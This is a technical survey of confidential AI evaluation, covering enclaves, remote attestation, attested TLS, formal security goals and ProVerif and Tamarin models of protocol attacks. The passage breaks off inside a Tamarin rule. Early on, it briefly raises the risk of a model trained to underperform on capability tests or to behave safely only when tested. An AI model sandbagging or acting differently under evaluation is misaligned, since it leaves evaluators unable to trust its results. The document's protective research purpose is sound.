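# Formal security analysis of attested channels and confidential AI evaluation protocols

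## Enclaves, attestation and secure channels in a confidential evaluation

A confidential AI evaluation tests a model without revealing the test questions to the model's owner or the model to the tester. Both parties send their secrets to an enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer with memory that even the computer's operator cannot read. The enclave runs the test and releases only the result. Neither party can inspect the machine in person, so each connects to it over an attested channel, which combines an encrypted connection with signed proof of the software running at the other end. In a formal security analysis, researchers model such a protocol mathematically and use a program to search for attacks or prove that the model permits none. They have analyzed several designs that are in use or proposed as internet standards, and have found serious flaws in some.

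### Two secrets and one machine

A developer holds model weights W, and an evaluator holds a set of tests T. They agree on a scoring program f, which runs the model on the tests and produces a result r = f(W, T). The host, which runs the physical machine, may be an outside cloud company, the developer or the evaluator.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what they believe is the first such evaluation with two real secrets. W was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model from Google DeepMind. T came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed those prompts before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was the evaluator. The evaluation ran on a Google Cloud server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip, both in their confidential modes. The developer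 and the host were therefore parts of one company, which is the least favorable arrangement for an evaluator because the party that must not see T also runs the machine that holds it.

An evaluator who uses the developer's ordinary API reveals the test questions, because the prompts arrive in plain text. They may then end up in training data, often by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in about half of them. Worse, a developer who knows the questions could deliberately train the model to underperform on a test of its capabilities, or to behave safely only on the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building such protections into AI hardware, gives this risk as a particular reason to keep test content secret. Contracts and promises not to log prompts help, but the evaluator cannot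 check that the developer keeps them.

Developers fear giving W to the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who steals the weights gets the benefit of that spending. Governments and developers also consider the security of weights important for national security and for preventing misuse. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark.

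An earlier trial used public stand-ins for the secret model and test questions. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied a set of biology questions; the run took under two hours once both were in the enclave, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* points out that the secrecy was incomplete, because Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code and the institute could see the model's architecture, though not its weights.

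Both sides must also agree on the program f, because a carelessly written or malicious f could copy T to the developer or W to the evaluator. In the running example, both sides read all of f and approve it. In the Gemini pilot, however, AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect, because the pilot's engineers judged that rebuilding the model's inference code from open-source layers alone would be too much work. AVERI's staff also decrypted and assessed the model's outputs themselves, so r evidently contained more than a single score in the pilot.

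### Enclaves and their evidence

The enclaves are mostly whole virtual machines, running on processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP extensions. When an enclave starts, the chip generates a fresh memory-encryption key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in RAM, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The host can still switch the enclave off, or delay or drop its network traffic.

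Encrypted memory does not help if the host has secretly started a different program or only pretends to have started an enclave. Remote attestation addresses this problem. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key, called the attestation key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone who receives a signature can trace it to the chip's certificate and then to the manufacturer's root key. Trask and colleagues note that the arrangement fails if the chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys. An enclave's user therefore relies on the host and the manufacturer not colluding.

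The chip signs a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software in the enclave. Each layer hashes the next before it passes control upward, from the firmware to the operating-system kernel and then to the application, so a change anywhere in the stack changes the measurement. The signed statement as a whole is the evidence. Sardar (2025), in *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, models the evidence of one draft internet protocol in a form that comes to this:

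> evidence = sign(attestation key, n ‖ hash(pk) ‖ state)

The sign ‖ joins values end to end. *State* holds the measurement and facts about the platform, such as firmware versions, and a careful recipient refuses versions that are too old. The nonce *n* is a random number that the recipient has just chosen, so its presence shows that the chip signed this evidence after the recipient asked. *pk* is the public half of a session signing key, which the enclave generates and will use to sign the connection's handshake. (Papers call the session key the ephemeral key, EK, or the TLS identity key, TIK.) Enclaves on the same machine share the platform's attestation key, but each has its own session signing key.

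Software inside the enclave passes the recipient's nonce and the hash of its own public key to the hardware, which signs both without interpreting them. A value included in the signed evidence to tie it to one connection is called a binder. Much of the formal work on attested channels concerns which binder a protocol needs.

A hash is useful to a recipient only if they know which program it belongs to. The cleanest solution is a reproducible build, in which the publisher releases the source code and anyone can compile it into a bit-identical copy to get the expected measurement. The lowest layers, processor microcode and security firmware, are closed source, so users have to trust the manufacturer. The pilot also used a Google guest operating system that outsiders cannot reproduce, because its build takes private signing keys as input.

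The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for attestation. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a set of roles, and one organisation may fill several of them.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence | The enclave and its platform |
| Verifier | Checks evidence against policy and expected values | Each party itself, or a service it trusts |
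| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The developer before sending W, the evaluator before sending T |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's signing ability | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever publishes or rebuilds the software |

RFC 9334 lists the protection of machine-learning models among its use cases for remote attestation. In that case, a manufacturer releases its model only to a customer's device that has passed attestation, so there is one relying party. A confidential evaluation is more complicated because two relying parties with opposed interests must accept the same enclave.

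Who acts as the verifier also matters. In Birkholz and colleagues' background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. In their passport model, the attester first obtains a verdict from a verifier and then presents it to relying parties. In Trask and colleagues' design, every participant verifies the evidence for itself, with no central service. Their pilot, however, relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, which they list as a limitation. Google was therefore the developer, the host and at least part of the verifier. The hardware signature still came from an Intel chip, but AVERI trusted Google for more than the design requires.

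Even two verifiers who check everything will probably run different code for different machines, because evidence formats vary by platform and cloud companies add their own wrappers. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trustee, an open-source verifier, handles Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as four separate platforms, because Microsoft's Azure cloud packages each of them differently from a bare machine.

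### The TLS 1.3 handshake

W and T travel to the enclave over TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. The developer and the evaluator each open their own connection as a client, and the enclave is the server. Rescorla's *RFC 9846* is the current specification of TLS 1.3 and replaced RFC 8446 in July 2026. The changes are small, and analyses of the older text mostly still apply, though the "master secret" is now called the "main secret".

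The full handshake, without the optional parts, runs as follows.

1. The client sends a ClientHello with a random value and a key share, gˣ, whose exponent x it keeps secret.
2. The server answers with a ServerHello containing its own random value and key share gʸ. Both sides can now compute gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they encrypt everything from here on. Neither yet knows who the other is.
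3. The server sends a Certificate message with its public signing key. On the web, a certificate authority has vouched that this key belongs to a named site.
4. The server sends CertificateVerify, a signature made with the matching private key over the handshake so far.
5. The server sends Finished, a keyed checksum over the handshake so far, under a key that only the two ends can derive. The client checks it, replies with its own Finished, and application data can flow.

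"The handshake so far" has an exact meaning. Each side keeps a transcript hash, Hash(M₁ ‖ M₂ ‖ … ‖ Mₙ), over all the messages up to that point. If an attacker alters even one bit of an earlier message, the two ends compute different hashes and the check on the signature or the checksum fails. The same hash goes into the keys, and different keys cover different stretches of the transcript:

| Secret | Computed from gˣʸ and the transcript up to |
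|---|---|
| Handshake traffic secrets | ServerHello |
| Application traffic secrets | the server's Finished |
| Exporter secret | the server's Finished |

The exporter secret exists for the benefit of other protocols. An application supplies a label and some context, and TLS derives a fresh value from them:

> exporter value = HKDF-Expand-Label(Derive-Secret(exporter secret, label, ""), "exporter", Hash(context), length)

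Both functions are one-way and built on a hash. The two ends of a connection obtain the same value, other connections give different ones, and an outsider cannot compute it, so it works much like a secret identifier for that connection. However, the exporter secret depends on the server's Finished message, which the server sends after its Certificate message, so evidence in the Certificate message cannot contain a value derived from that secret.

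TLS on its own gives the client an authenticated key and a private channel to whoever holds it, but no information about that party's software. *Towards Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, Niemi and colleagues, 2024) describes TLS as good for network security but not for endpoint security. An evaluator who sees a valid certificate for a cloud company's server still cannot tell whether the server is running f or a program that saves T to disk.

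### Attestation before, during or after the handshake

Attested TLS combines attestation with a TLS channel, and designs differ mainly in when the chip signs the evidence. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) classifies them by whether this happens before, during or after the TLS handshake. The evidence describes the enclave only at the moment of signing, so the timing determines what a client learns about it.

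In pre-handshake attestation, the enclave obtains evidence containing the hash of its session signing key before any client connects. Intel's RA-TLS works this way, and several widely used enclave toolkits, including Gramine and Open Enclave, have adopted it. This approach requires no changes to TLS, and the server can reuse the evidence for many clients. But the evidence may be old, and a client that cannot trust the machine's clock cannot tell how old it is.

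In intra-handshake attestation, the evidence is signed between the ClientHello and the Certificate message. The client sends a nonce in its ClientHello, and the server returns evidence that includes it. The best-studied example is an IETF draft that researchers call TLS-a. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes how both RA-TLS and TLS-a send the evidence in place of the usual certificate and sign CertificateVerify with the session signing key. Supporters of intra-handshake attestation hope to save a round trip, but measurements by Markus Rudy, which Sardar reproduces, suggest that the saving is minor. Setting up the connection and delivering the evidence took a median of 1,020 milliseconds on Intel TDX and 140 on AMD SEV-SNP. Checking the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds, while a bare connection to a neighbouring machine took under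 2. The saving would matter more between continents, where a round trip takes longer.

In post-handshake attestation, the two ends finish an ordinary TLS handshake and then exchange evidence over the connection. The client withholds its secrets until it has accepted the evidence. The exporter is available by this point, and the client can request new evidence at any time during a long session. Google, Microsoft and the enclave platform SCONE use this placement. It requires more work from the application, which must enforce the wait, though a separate layer or proxy can do that instead. IETF participant Yaroslav Rosomakho objects that a delay just after connecting may disrupt streaming applications more than a slow handshake would.

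Sardar argues for post-handshake attestation in general, and the case seems strong for an evaluation. A one-second delay is trivial compared with the time needed to upload a model's weights. More importantly, the weights W reach the enclave only after the developer's handshake. Evidence from before or during that handshake cannot cover them, so an evaluator who wants proof that the enclave has loaded the right model needs later evidence or some other statement from the program f.

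Published descriptions do not always specify when attestation happens relative to the TLS handshake. Trask and colleagues write that their enclave generates a key pair at boot and embeds the public key in the attestation report, and that each user supplies a nonce. They do not say whether the report is requested before, during or after the handshake, or which handshake messages the enclave signs with the matching private key. Modeling the protocol requires settling these details first.

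### Why researchers check these protocols by machine

A symbolic verifier, such as ProVerif or Tamarin, takes a model of a protocol and a list of properties and reasons about all the runs the model allows. It treats messages as formal terms and cryptography as perfect, so nobody can produce sign(k, m) without the key k. The attacker controls the network. It can read, block, reorder and replay messages, open its own connections, and build new messages from the terms it has learned. This is called a Dolev-Yao attacker, and TLS also aims to withstand an attacker with complete control of the network. The assumption is close to reality in a confidential evaluation, because the host operates the network connection that carries every message to the enclave. Sardar, Niemi and colleagues list four possible outcomes of verification: a proof, an attack, a failure to prove the property, and no result.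 They slightly extended an existing model of TLS, which ran for a month on a high-end server, and then wrote a new model from scratch.

People reviewing a protocol by hand tend to follow the run its designers intended, in which each message can look sensible. Flaws usually appear in unintended runs, where an attacker combines messages from several connections, and the number of such runs is unlimited. Combining two protocols makes review harder, because TLS and attestation can each be sound while their combination is not. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, used ProVerif to analyse the eighth version of the TLS-a draft, a design already proposed to the IETF for adoption, and found that it broke the server authentication that plain TLS provides. The IETF has since set up a separate working group for attested TLS, called SEAT,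 which Sardar (2026) describes as the first IETF working group to have formal analysis in its charter.

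## Stating the security goals of a two-party evaluation

Verifiers such as ProVerif and Tamarin check only the properties that an analyst has written as formulas. In the running example, the parties fear leaks of W and T. The evaluator also fears that the developer will submit a different model from the one it sells, or that the host will pass off an old result as new. The analyst has to write a formula for each of these fears, or it will go unchecked even if all the other proofs succeed.

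### Events and two kinds of property

The formulas refer to events, which are labels the analyst attaches to protocol steps without affecting the run. SendW(W)@i means the developer released W at time i, and K(x)@j means the attacker knows x at time j. A trace is the sequence of events in one run. A trace property must hold in every trace, so a single trace that violates it refutes it and describes the attack.

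The simplest form of secrecy is a trace property, which holds if the attacker cannot derive the secret in any trace. The tutorial *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) expresses it by adding a monitor that listens on a public channel and raises an event if anyone sends it the secret. Researchers call this weak secrecy because it fails only when the attacker gets the whole value. An attacker who had half of the weights, or nine out of ten test questions, would not violate it. The analyst can claim secrecy for each question separately, but a developer could still confirm a guess about what T contains without violating those claims.

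A toy example in *Property Specification*, a chapter of the Tamarin manual, shows the problem. A protocol generates two random values, a and b, and publishes a. It then encrypts one of them under a public key and publishes the ciphertext. The attacker never learns b, so weak secrecy holds. But the attacker can encrypt a, compare the result with the published ciphertext, and learn which value the protocol encrypted. Similarly, if an evaluator published a plain hash of a test question, a developer could hash a guess and check whether it matched.

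An equivalence property rules this out by comparing two versions of the system that differ only in the secret. It holds if the attacker cannot tell which version it faces. In the manual's voting example, two voters swap their votes, the total stays the same, and the attacker should see no difference. An evaluation has the same structure, because r is public and the inputs behind it are secret.

### Seven goals for the evaluation

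Both parties need to refer to W and T without revealing them, so they use commitments. The commitment com(W, k) is a hash of W together with a random value k. It hides W, and the developer cannot later claim that it stood for other weights. Before the run, the parties, p and q, agree on a contract c = ⟨s, f, w, t⟩, in which s is a fresh session number, w = com(W, k) and t = com(T, l). The event Approve records that a party has agreed to a contract, Start that it has opened the session, Run that the enclave has computed a result, and Accept that a party has accepted a result.

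| Goal | Formula | Kind | The attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of W | SendW(W)@i ⇒ no j with K(W)@j | Trace | Evaluator and host |
| Secrecy of T | SendT(T)@i ⇒ no j with K(T)@j | Trace | Developer and host |
| Integrity of the result | Accept(p, q, c, r) ⇒ for some W, k, T, l: w = com(W, k), t = com(T, l) and r = f(W, T) | Trace | The other party and host |
| Agreement on all inputs | Accept(p, q, c, r) ⇒ Approve(q, p, c) | Trace | Host |
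| Freshness | Accept(p, q, c, r)@i ⇒ Start(p, c)@k and Run(c, r)@j, with k < j < i | Trace | The other party and host |
| At most one run | Run(c, r)@i and Run(c, r′)@j ⇒ i = j | Trace | Either party and host |
| Nothing beyond r | If f(W₀, T) = f(W₁, T), the runs with W₀ and W₁ look the same; likewise for T₀ and T₁ | Equivalence | As for the secrecy of W or of T |

Whether a secrecy claim holds can depend on which participant makes it. In another of the manual's examples, A encrypts a random value for B, and both claim that the value is secret. A's claim is true, but B's is false because anyone, including the attacker, can encrypt a value for B. The formulas for W and T therefore refer to the moment when the owner sends the secret, not when it arrives in the enclave. The owner must also have sent it to the right place. The tutorial shows that a secret leaks trivially if its owner opens a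 session with the attacker, so analysts limit the claim to sessions between honest participants. In the evaluation, the developer should record SendW only after accepting evidence for f.

If f is deterministic, integrity also guarantees that both parties accept the same r, because the commitments fix W and T. Language models often sample their answers at random. In that case, the contract should also fix the random seed, or the analyst should add a formula that requires equal results.

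The limit on runs protects W from an evaluator who submits many tests and reconstructs the model from honest results. For a limit of N, the formula would require that among any N + 1 runs, two are the same run. Tamarin's manual lists nearly the same formula as a restriction called OnlyOnce, but a restriction makes the tool discard every trace that violates it. An analyst who copied the restriction would therefore assume the limit instead of proving it.

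The property "nothing beyond r" needs the condition that the two results are equal. Without it, the property would be false for any useful test, because different scores make two models easy to tell apart. W₀ and W₁ should also be the same size, since encryption does not normally hide length. The formula covers the program f as well as the messages around it, and the proof for f needs other methods.

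### How much the two ends must agree on

The agreement goal in the table is one of several possible strengths. Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, ranked four of them, and protocol analysts still use his ranking. An initiator I finishes a run, believes that it has talked to a responder R and exchanged data n, and records Accept(I, R, n), which most papers call Commit. R records Running with its own name, the partner it believes it has and the data it saw. The properties differ in how much of R's record has to match. In this table, I₂ and n₂ can be anything:

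| Property | What Accept(I, R, n) requires |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | Running(R, I₂, n₂) |
| Weak agreement | Running(R, I, n₂) |
| Non-injective agreement | Running(R, I, n) |
| Injective agreement | Running(R, I, n), and no other Accept with n |
| One-way non-injective agreement | Running(R, I₂, n) |
| One-way injective agreement | Running(R, I₂, n), and no other Accept with n |

The first four rows come from Lowe. The tutorial uses an attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol to show how aliveness differs from weak agreement. Alice opens a session with the attacker, who uses her messages to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. Aliveness holds because Alice did run the protocol, but weak agreement fails because she ran it with the attacker, not Bob. Injective agreement adds protection against replay by requiring a separate run for each acceptance.

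Lowe's properties from weak agreement upward all require R to name I correctly. A TLS server usually cannot do this, because the client presents no certificate. Sardar (2025) formalizes this objection in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*. He argues that the formula e₁(server, client) ⇒ e₂(server, client), where e₁ is an event at the client and e₂ is one at the server, fails wherever the two events are placed in the protocol. An analyst using Lowe's hierarchy therefore cannot express that TLS resists replay, because injective agreement also requires the server to name the client, which is unrelated to replay.

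Wilson, Asplund and Johansson had identified the same gap in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* and defined the two one-way properties in the table. They note that an earlier proof of server authentication for a draft of TLS 1.3 in effect used the non-injective property, so it did not rule out replay. Sardar's alternative hierarchy has three levels (aliveness, one-way non-injective agreement and one-way injective agreement), each with a "recent" version.

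Wilson and colleagues prove that neither weak agreement nor one-way agreement implies the other, so Sardar is not quite right to call weak agreement stronger. In one of their example protocols, R names I correctly but the two hold different data, so the protocol has weak agreement but not one-way agreement. Sardar's practical point still holds, because weak agreement requires something that a server with anonymous clients cannot provide.

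"Recent" means that R acted after I began. Injective agreement does not guarantee this if the attacker can predict n. If I numbers its sessions with a counter, the attacker can ask R for the answer to session 8 in advance and hand it over when session 8 begins. Wilson and colleagues call this a preplay attack. A malicious host could use it to collect evidence from a sound enclave, replace the software, and present the evidence later. Wilson and colleagues prove that a new nonce at the start of every session is enough to make injective agreement recent. In their case study of remote attestation, non-injective one-way agreement prevents tampering with the measurements, and the recent injective version prevents both replay and preplay.

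A confidential evaluation seems to need both one-way and mutual agreement. With one-way agreement, a developer connecting to the enclave knows that it has reached the program f. The developer and the evaluator, however, each need to know who the other is, because the evaluator wants a result about this developer's model and the developer has agreed to be tested only by this evaluator. The agreement goal in the evaluation table is therefore Lowe's non-injective agreement, with Approve in place of Running.

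### The correlation property

Agreement requires a matching event to exist. Attested TLS also needs a property that forbids mismatches, which Sardar calls the correlation property:

> for all x, y, z: e₁(x, y) and e₂(x, z) ⇒ y = z

If the client and the server agree on the first value, they also agree on the second. The formula holds trivially if either event never happens, so it does not prove that a server took part.

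*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) uses x for a piece of evidence, and y and z for the connection keys that the client and the enclave associate with it. In a relay attack, an attacker connects to a genuine enclave, obtains evidence and forwards it over a separate connection to the developer, who is the client here. The evidence is authentic and fresh, but the developer shares a key with the attacker and the enclave computed a different one, so y ≠ z and the property fails.

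The property has three versions, each concerning a different key. Level 1 concerns the shared secret gˣʸ, level 2 the client's handshake traffic key, and level 3 the client's application traffic key. Each key depends on everything that went into the one before, so level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. Sardar considers level 2 insufficient. The client's handshake key encrypts only the client's Finished message, and the two ends derive it before the server has authenticated itself. In the evaluation, W and T are encrypted with the application key, so level 3 is the relevant one.

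### The goal list for attested TLS

The correlation property is one of a modular set of goals that Sardar and colleagues present for comparing attested TLS protocols. The G-RA goals concern remote attestation, the G-TLS goals concern TLS, and the G-C goals concern the composition of the two.

| Goal | Requirement | Type of property |
|---|---|---|
| G-RA1 | The evidence reaches the client unaltered | One-way non-injective agreement |
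| G-RA2 | The evidence is recent and belongs to this request | Recent one-way injective agreement |
| G-RA3 | The client never completes a connection while the attacker knows the private attestation key | One-way non-injective agreement |
| G-RA4 | The same for the private session signing key | One-way non-injective agreement |
| G-TLS1 | The same for the key that encrypts the client's data | One-way non-injective agreement |
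| G-TLS2 | The client authenticates the server | Recent one-way non-injective agreement |
| G-C1 | The server that the client authenticated also produced the evidence | Correlation, at each of the three levels |
| G-C2 | Both ends agree on all attestation and TLS parameters | Recent one-way injective agreement |

G-RA3, G-RA4 and G-TLS1 look more like secrecy goals than agreement goals. In ProVerif, Sardar writes them to rule out any case where the client has finished and the attacker knows the key. The label "agreement" presumably comes from the full versions, which make an exception when particular keys have leaked, so that a leak can take the place of the matching event in an agreement property.

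Compared with the seven evaluation goals, the list covers the route to the enclave and little of what happens there:

| Evaluation goal | Covered by the attested-TLS list | New |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of W and T | The journey to the enclave (G-RA3, G-RA4, G-TLS1, G-C1) | Everything after arrival |
| Integrity of the result | The measurement of f (G-RA1) | Which W and T the program used, and whether r is its output |
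| Agreement on all inputs | One client and the enclave, on one connection (G-C2) | Two clients with the same contract |
| Freshness | The evidence (G-RA2) | The run that produced r |
| At most one run | Nothing | All of it |
| Nothing beyond r | Nothing | All of it |

Adding a second client allows an attack that the attested-TLS goals do not rule out. Suppose the host starts two enclaves, both running f, and connects the developer to one and the evaluator to the other. Each party receives genuine, fresh evidence that matches its own connection, so every goal on the attested-TLS list can hold. The host then loads other weights into the evaluator's enclave, and the evaluator receives a correct score for the wrong model. This violates the integrity formula, because r does not match the weights in the contract. To satisfy the formula, f has to check W and T against their commitments before it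 runs the evaluation.

The enclave must also know which client is the evaluator. The three correlation goals in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) correspond to the levels of G-C1, but the paper models only server authentication and makes no claim about other configurations. Sardar's earlier analysis also leaves out attacks that occur between checking an enclave and using it. These are reasonable limits for a channel protocol. The list of goals was still open to additions in November 2025, when Sardar asked the SEAT working group whether there were others that could be verified.

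### An ideal evaluator instead of a list

Any list of security goals can omit something, so cryptographers often describe an imaginary trusted party that does the job perfectly, called an ideal functionality, and prove that the real protocol is as secure. In the running example, this party would receive W from the developer and T from the evaluator, compute f(W, T) once, and give r to both. This one definition covers secrecy, integrity, agreement and the limit on runs. The proof relies on a simulator, an algorithm given only what the trusted party would reveal to the attacker. If the simulator can produce messages that look exactly like the real ones, the real messages reveal nothing more.

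Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, wrote such a definition for the hardware. Their functionality, G_att, stands for all the genuine processors in the world and holds one manufacturer's key pair, of which anyone can request the public half. It offers two main operations:

1. *Install* takes a program from the owner of a genuine processor, creates an enclave with empty memory, and returns a random identifier, eid.
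2. *Resume* takes an eid and an input, runs the program on the input and the enclave's memory, stores the new memory, and returns the output with a signature.

> signature = sign(manufacturer's key, session ‖ eid ‖ program ‖ output)

Because an enclave keeps state between calls, it can enforce a limit on them. Pass and colleagues give the example of a hospital that places a sensitive database on a cloud server and lets analysts query it until they have used up a privacy budget. They prove that G_att makes this possible, and that idealized program obfuscation or stateless hardware does not. Under the definition, a host could still get around a careless limit by installing the program again to get a second enclave whose counter starts at zero. To prevent this, the developer has to give W to only one eid.

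The most surprising result from Pass and colleagues is that two parties can securely compute any function of their secrets if both have a processor, but if one has none, this is impossible in general without further setup. The impossibility arises because every application shares the manufacturer's key, so a signature from one protocol remains valid outside it. An attacker can show that signature to a third party as proof that somebody honest took part, whereas an ideal trusted party would leave no such evidence. When both parties have processors, the signature doesn't prove this, since the attacker could have made it on its own machine.

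A typical confidential evaluation has one machine with a secure processor and two clients without one, which is the difficult case. Pass and colleagues solve it with a public reference string and a set of personal keys that honest parties never request. The keys open backdoors in the enclave program that only the simulator needs. The impossibility result is a weak argument against single-enclave evaluations, because an evaluator may well want a receipt to show to others. But it does mean that an enclave is not literally a trusted third party, although people often assume it is.

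The same paper deals with fairness, a goal that the seven formulas omit. Fairness means that either both parties learn r or neither does. Pass and colleagues prove that fairness is impossible for functions in general when only one side has a processor, even if that processor has a trusted clock. A host that sides with the developer may therefore be able to withhold a bad score from the evaluator.

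The best argument for this approach is that its security proofs hold under composition. Pass and colleagues work in the universal composability framework, in which a protocol proven secure stays secure whatever other protocols run beside it. By contrast, a proof that a protocol meets a list of goals covers only the protocols in the model, which is a serious limitation for attested TLS because it is itself a composition of two protocols.

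However, the framework does not address much of the practical problem. Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing processor meets their definition. They assume secure channels between the parties and do not model TLS, so their analysis does not cover which connection key to put in the evidence. Their two-processor protocol depends on anonymous attestation, which shows only that some genuine processor signed. By contrast, Sardar wants the client to verify the identity of the infrastructure, so that a host cannot divert the client to another machine.

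An analyst can apply some of the ideal approach in a symbolic tool by using an equivalence property to compare a protocol with an ideal version of itself, as *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* explains. To check equivalence, Tamarin must find a counterpart in one version for every possible step in the other, and according to its manual, this search may take very long or never finish. For a whole evaluation, it is probably more practical to prove the six trace properties first and use equivalence only for "nothing beyond r", which has no trace formula.

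## Building a protocol model in ProVerif or Tamarin

Besides the formulas, a verifier needs a model that lists the steps each participant takes. The tool supplies the attacker. ProVerif and Tamarin use different languages and search methods, and a small protocol with a deliberate flaw shows how both work:

1. The client, here the developer, sends a fresh nonce n.
2. The enclave returns signed evidence containing its measurement and n. Beside the evidence, unsigned, it sends a public key it has just generated.
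3. The client checks the evidence and sends W, encrypted under that public key.

A single public-key encryption stands in for TLS.

### The example in ProVerif

ProVerif reads a dialect of the applied pi calculus, a small language for processes that run side by side and exchange messages. In this language, `new` creates a fresh value, `in` and `out` receive and send messages, and `!` starts any number of copies of a process. Blanchet, Smyth and colleagues (2023), in *ProVerif 2.05*, document the full syntax. Here is the example, with comments between `(*` and `*)`:

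```
free c: channel.               (* the network, open to the attacker *)
free W: bitstring [private].   (* the weights *)
const meas: bitstring.         (* the expected measurement of f *)

type skey.  type vkey.         (* signing and verification keys *)
fun vk(skey): vkey.
fun sign(bitstring, skey): bitstring.
reduc forall m: bitstring, k: skey; checksign(sign(m, k), vk(k)) = m.

type dkey.  type ekey.         (* decryption and encryption keys *)
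fun pub(dkey): ekey.
fun aenc(bitstring, ekey): bitstring.
reduc forall m: bitstring, k: dkey; adec(aenc(m, pub(k)), k) = m.

event Received(bitstring).
query attacker(W).             (* can the attacker obtain W? *)

let Client(v: vkey) =
  new n: bitstring;
  out(c, n);
  in(c, (ev: bitstring, pk: ekey));
  let (=meas, =n) = checksign(ev, v) in   (* stop unless both match *)
  out(c, aenc(W, pk)).

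let Enclave(ak: skey) =
  in(c, n: bitstring);
  new sk: dkey;
  out(c, (sign((meas, n), ak), pub(sk)));  (* key outside signature *)
  in(c, x: bitstring);
  let w = adec(x, sk) in
  event Received(w).

process
  new ak: skey;                (* the attestation key *)
  out(c, vk(ak));
  (!Client(vk(ak)) | !Enclave(ak))
```

The two `reduc` lines define the cryptography. Checking a signature returns the signed message, and decryption works only with the matching key. No line lets anyone derive `k` from `sign(m, k)` or `pub(k)`, so the attacker cannot recover `k` from them.

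ProVerif translates the processes into Horn clauses, which are rules with any number of conditions and one conclusion. It then combines the clauses by a procedure called resolution to find out whether the attacker can reach the forbidden conclusion. Blanchet, in *Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif*, explains that the method covers an unlimited number of sessions and messages of any size. In the clauses, attacker(x) means that the attacker can obtain x. Slightly simplified, these are the ones that matter here:

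| Origin | Clause |
|---|---|
| Anyone can compute a public key | attacker(k) ⇒ attacker(pub(k)) |
| Anyone with the key can decrypt | attacker(aenc(m, pub(k))) and attacker(k) ⇒ attacker(m) |
| The client's first message | attacker(n) |
| The enclave's reply | attacker(x) ⇒ attacker(sign((meas, x), ak)) |
| The client's second message | attacker(sign((meas, n), ak)) and attacker(pk) ⇒ attacker(aenc(W, pk)) |

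Working through the clauses by hand gives a substitution attack:

1. The attacker forwards the client's n to the genuine enclave, which returns valid evidence and its own public key.
2. The attacker keeps the evidence but replaces the public key with pub(k), for a k of its own choosing.
3. The client finds the signature, measurement and nonce all correct, and sends aenc(W, pub(k)).
4. The attacker decrypts W with k.

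The repair is to include a hash of the public key in the signed evidence. It requires one new declaration and a change to one line in each process:

```
fun h(ekey): bitstring.
(* enclave *)  out(c, (sign((meas, n, h(pub(sk))), ak), pub(sk)));
(* client  *)  let (=meas, =n, =h(pk)) = checksign(ev, v) in
```

The client now encrypts W only under a key whose hash appears in the signed evidence. Only the enclave produces such signatures, and it hashes only keys it generated itself. It never sends the matching sk, and in a symbolic model two different keys never have the same hash. The attacker therefore cannot obtain W. A fuller model would also let the attacker run its own programs on the platform and steal keys.

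In a larger protocol, one key may sign several kinds of message, and an attacker may be able to pass one kind off as another. Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn (2023), in *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves*, prevent this by tagging every signed or encrypted payload with its type. They use the tags in both their Tamarin model and their implementation. If the implementation lacked them, proofs about the model would provide little assurance about the code.

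### Why ProVerif can report a false attack

Horn clauses do not record how often a step has happened, so ProVerif can use a clause any number of times. Suppose an enclave holds two halves of a key, releases whichever half the client requests, and then shuts down. The real enclave releases only one half, but in ProVerif's clauses the attacker can request both and reconstruct the key.

This approximation never hides an attack. OCaml's *proverif Documentation* states that the tool can give false attacks, but that any property it claims to prove does hold in the model. ProVerif gives one of three answers:

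- *True* means that no derivation of the attack exists, so the property holds.
- *False* means that ProVerif found a derivation and reconstructed an actual run of the protocol from it.
- *Cannot be proved* means that it found a derivation but could not turn it into a run. The attack may be false, as with the two halves of the key, or it may be real, so the analyst has to examine it.

ProVerif may also run forever. Recent versions let analysts add helper lemmas and have the tool track selected steps more precisely, which removes some false attacks.

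### The example in Tamarin

Tamarin describes the state of the world as a multiset of facts, meaning a collection in which the same fact can appear more than once. A rule removes some facts and adds others. The flawed enclave's reply looks like this:

```
rule Enclave_reply:
  [ !AttKey(~ak), In(n), Fr(~sk) ]
  --[ Replied(n, pk(~sk)) ]->
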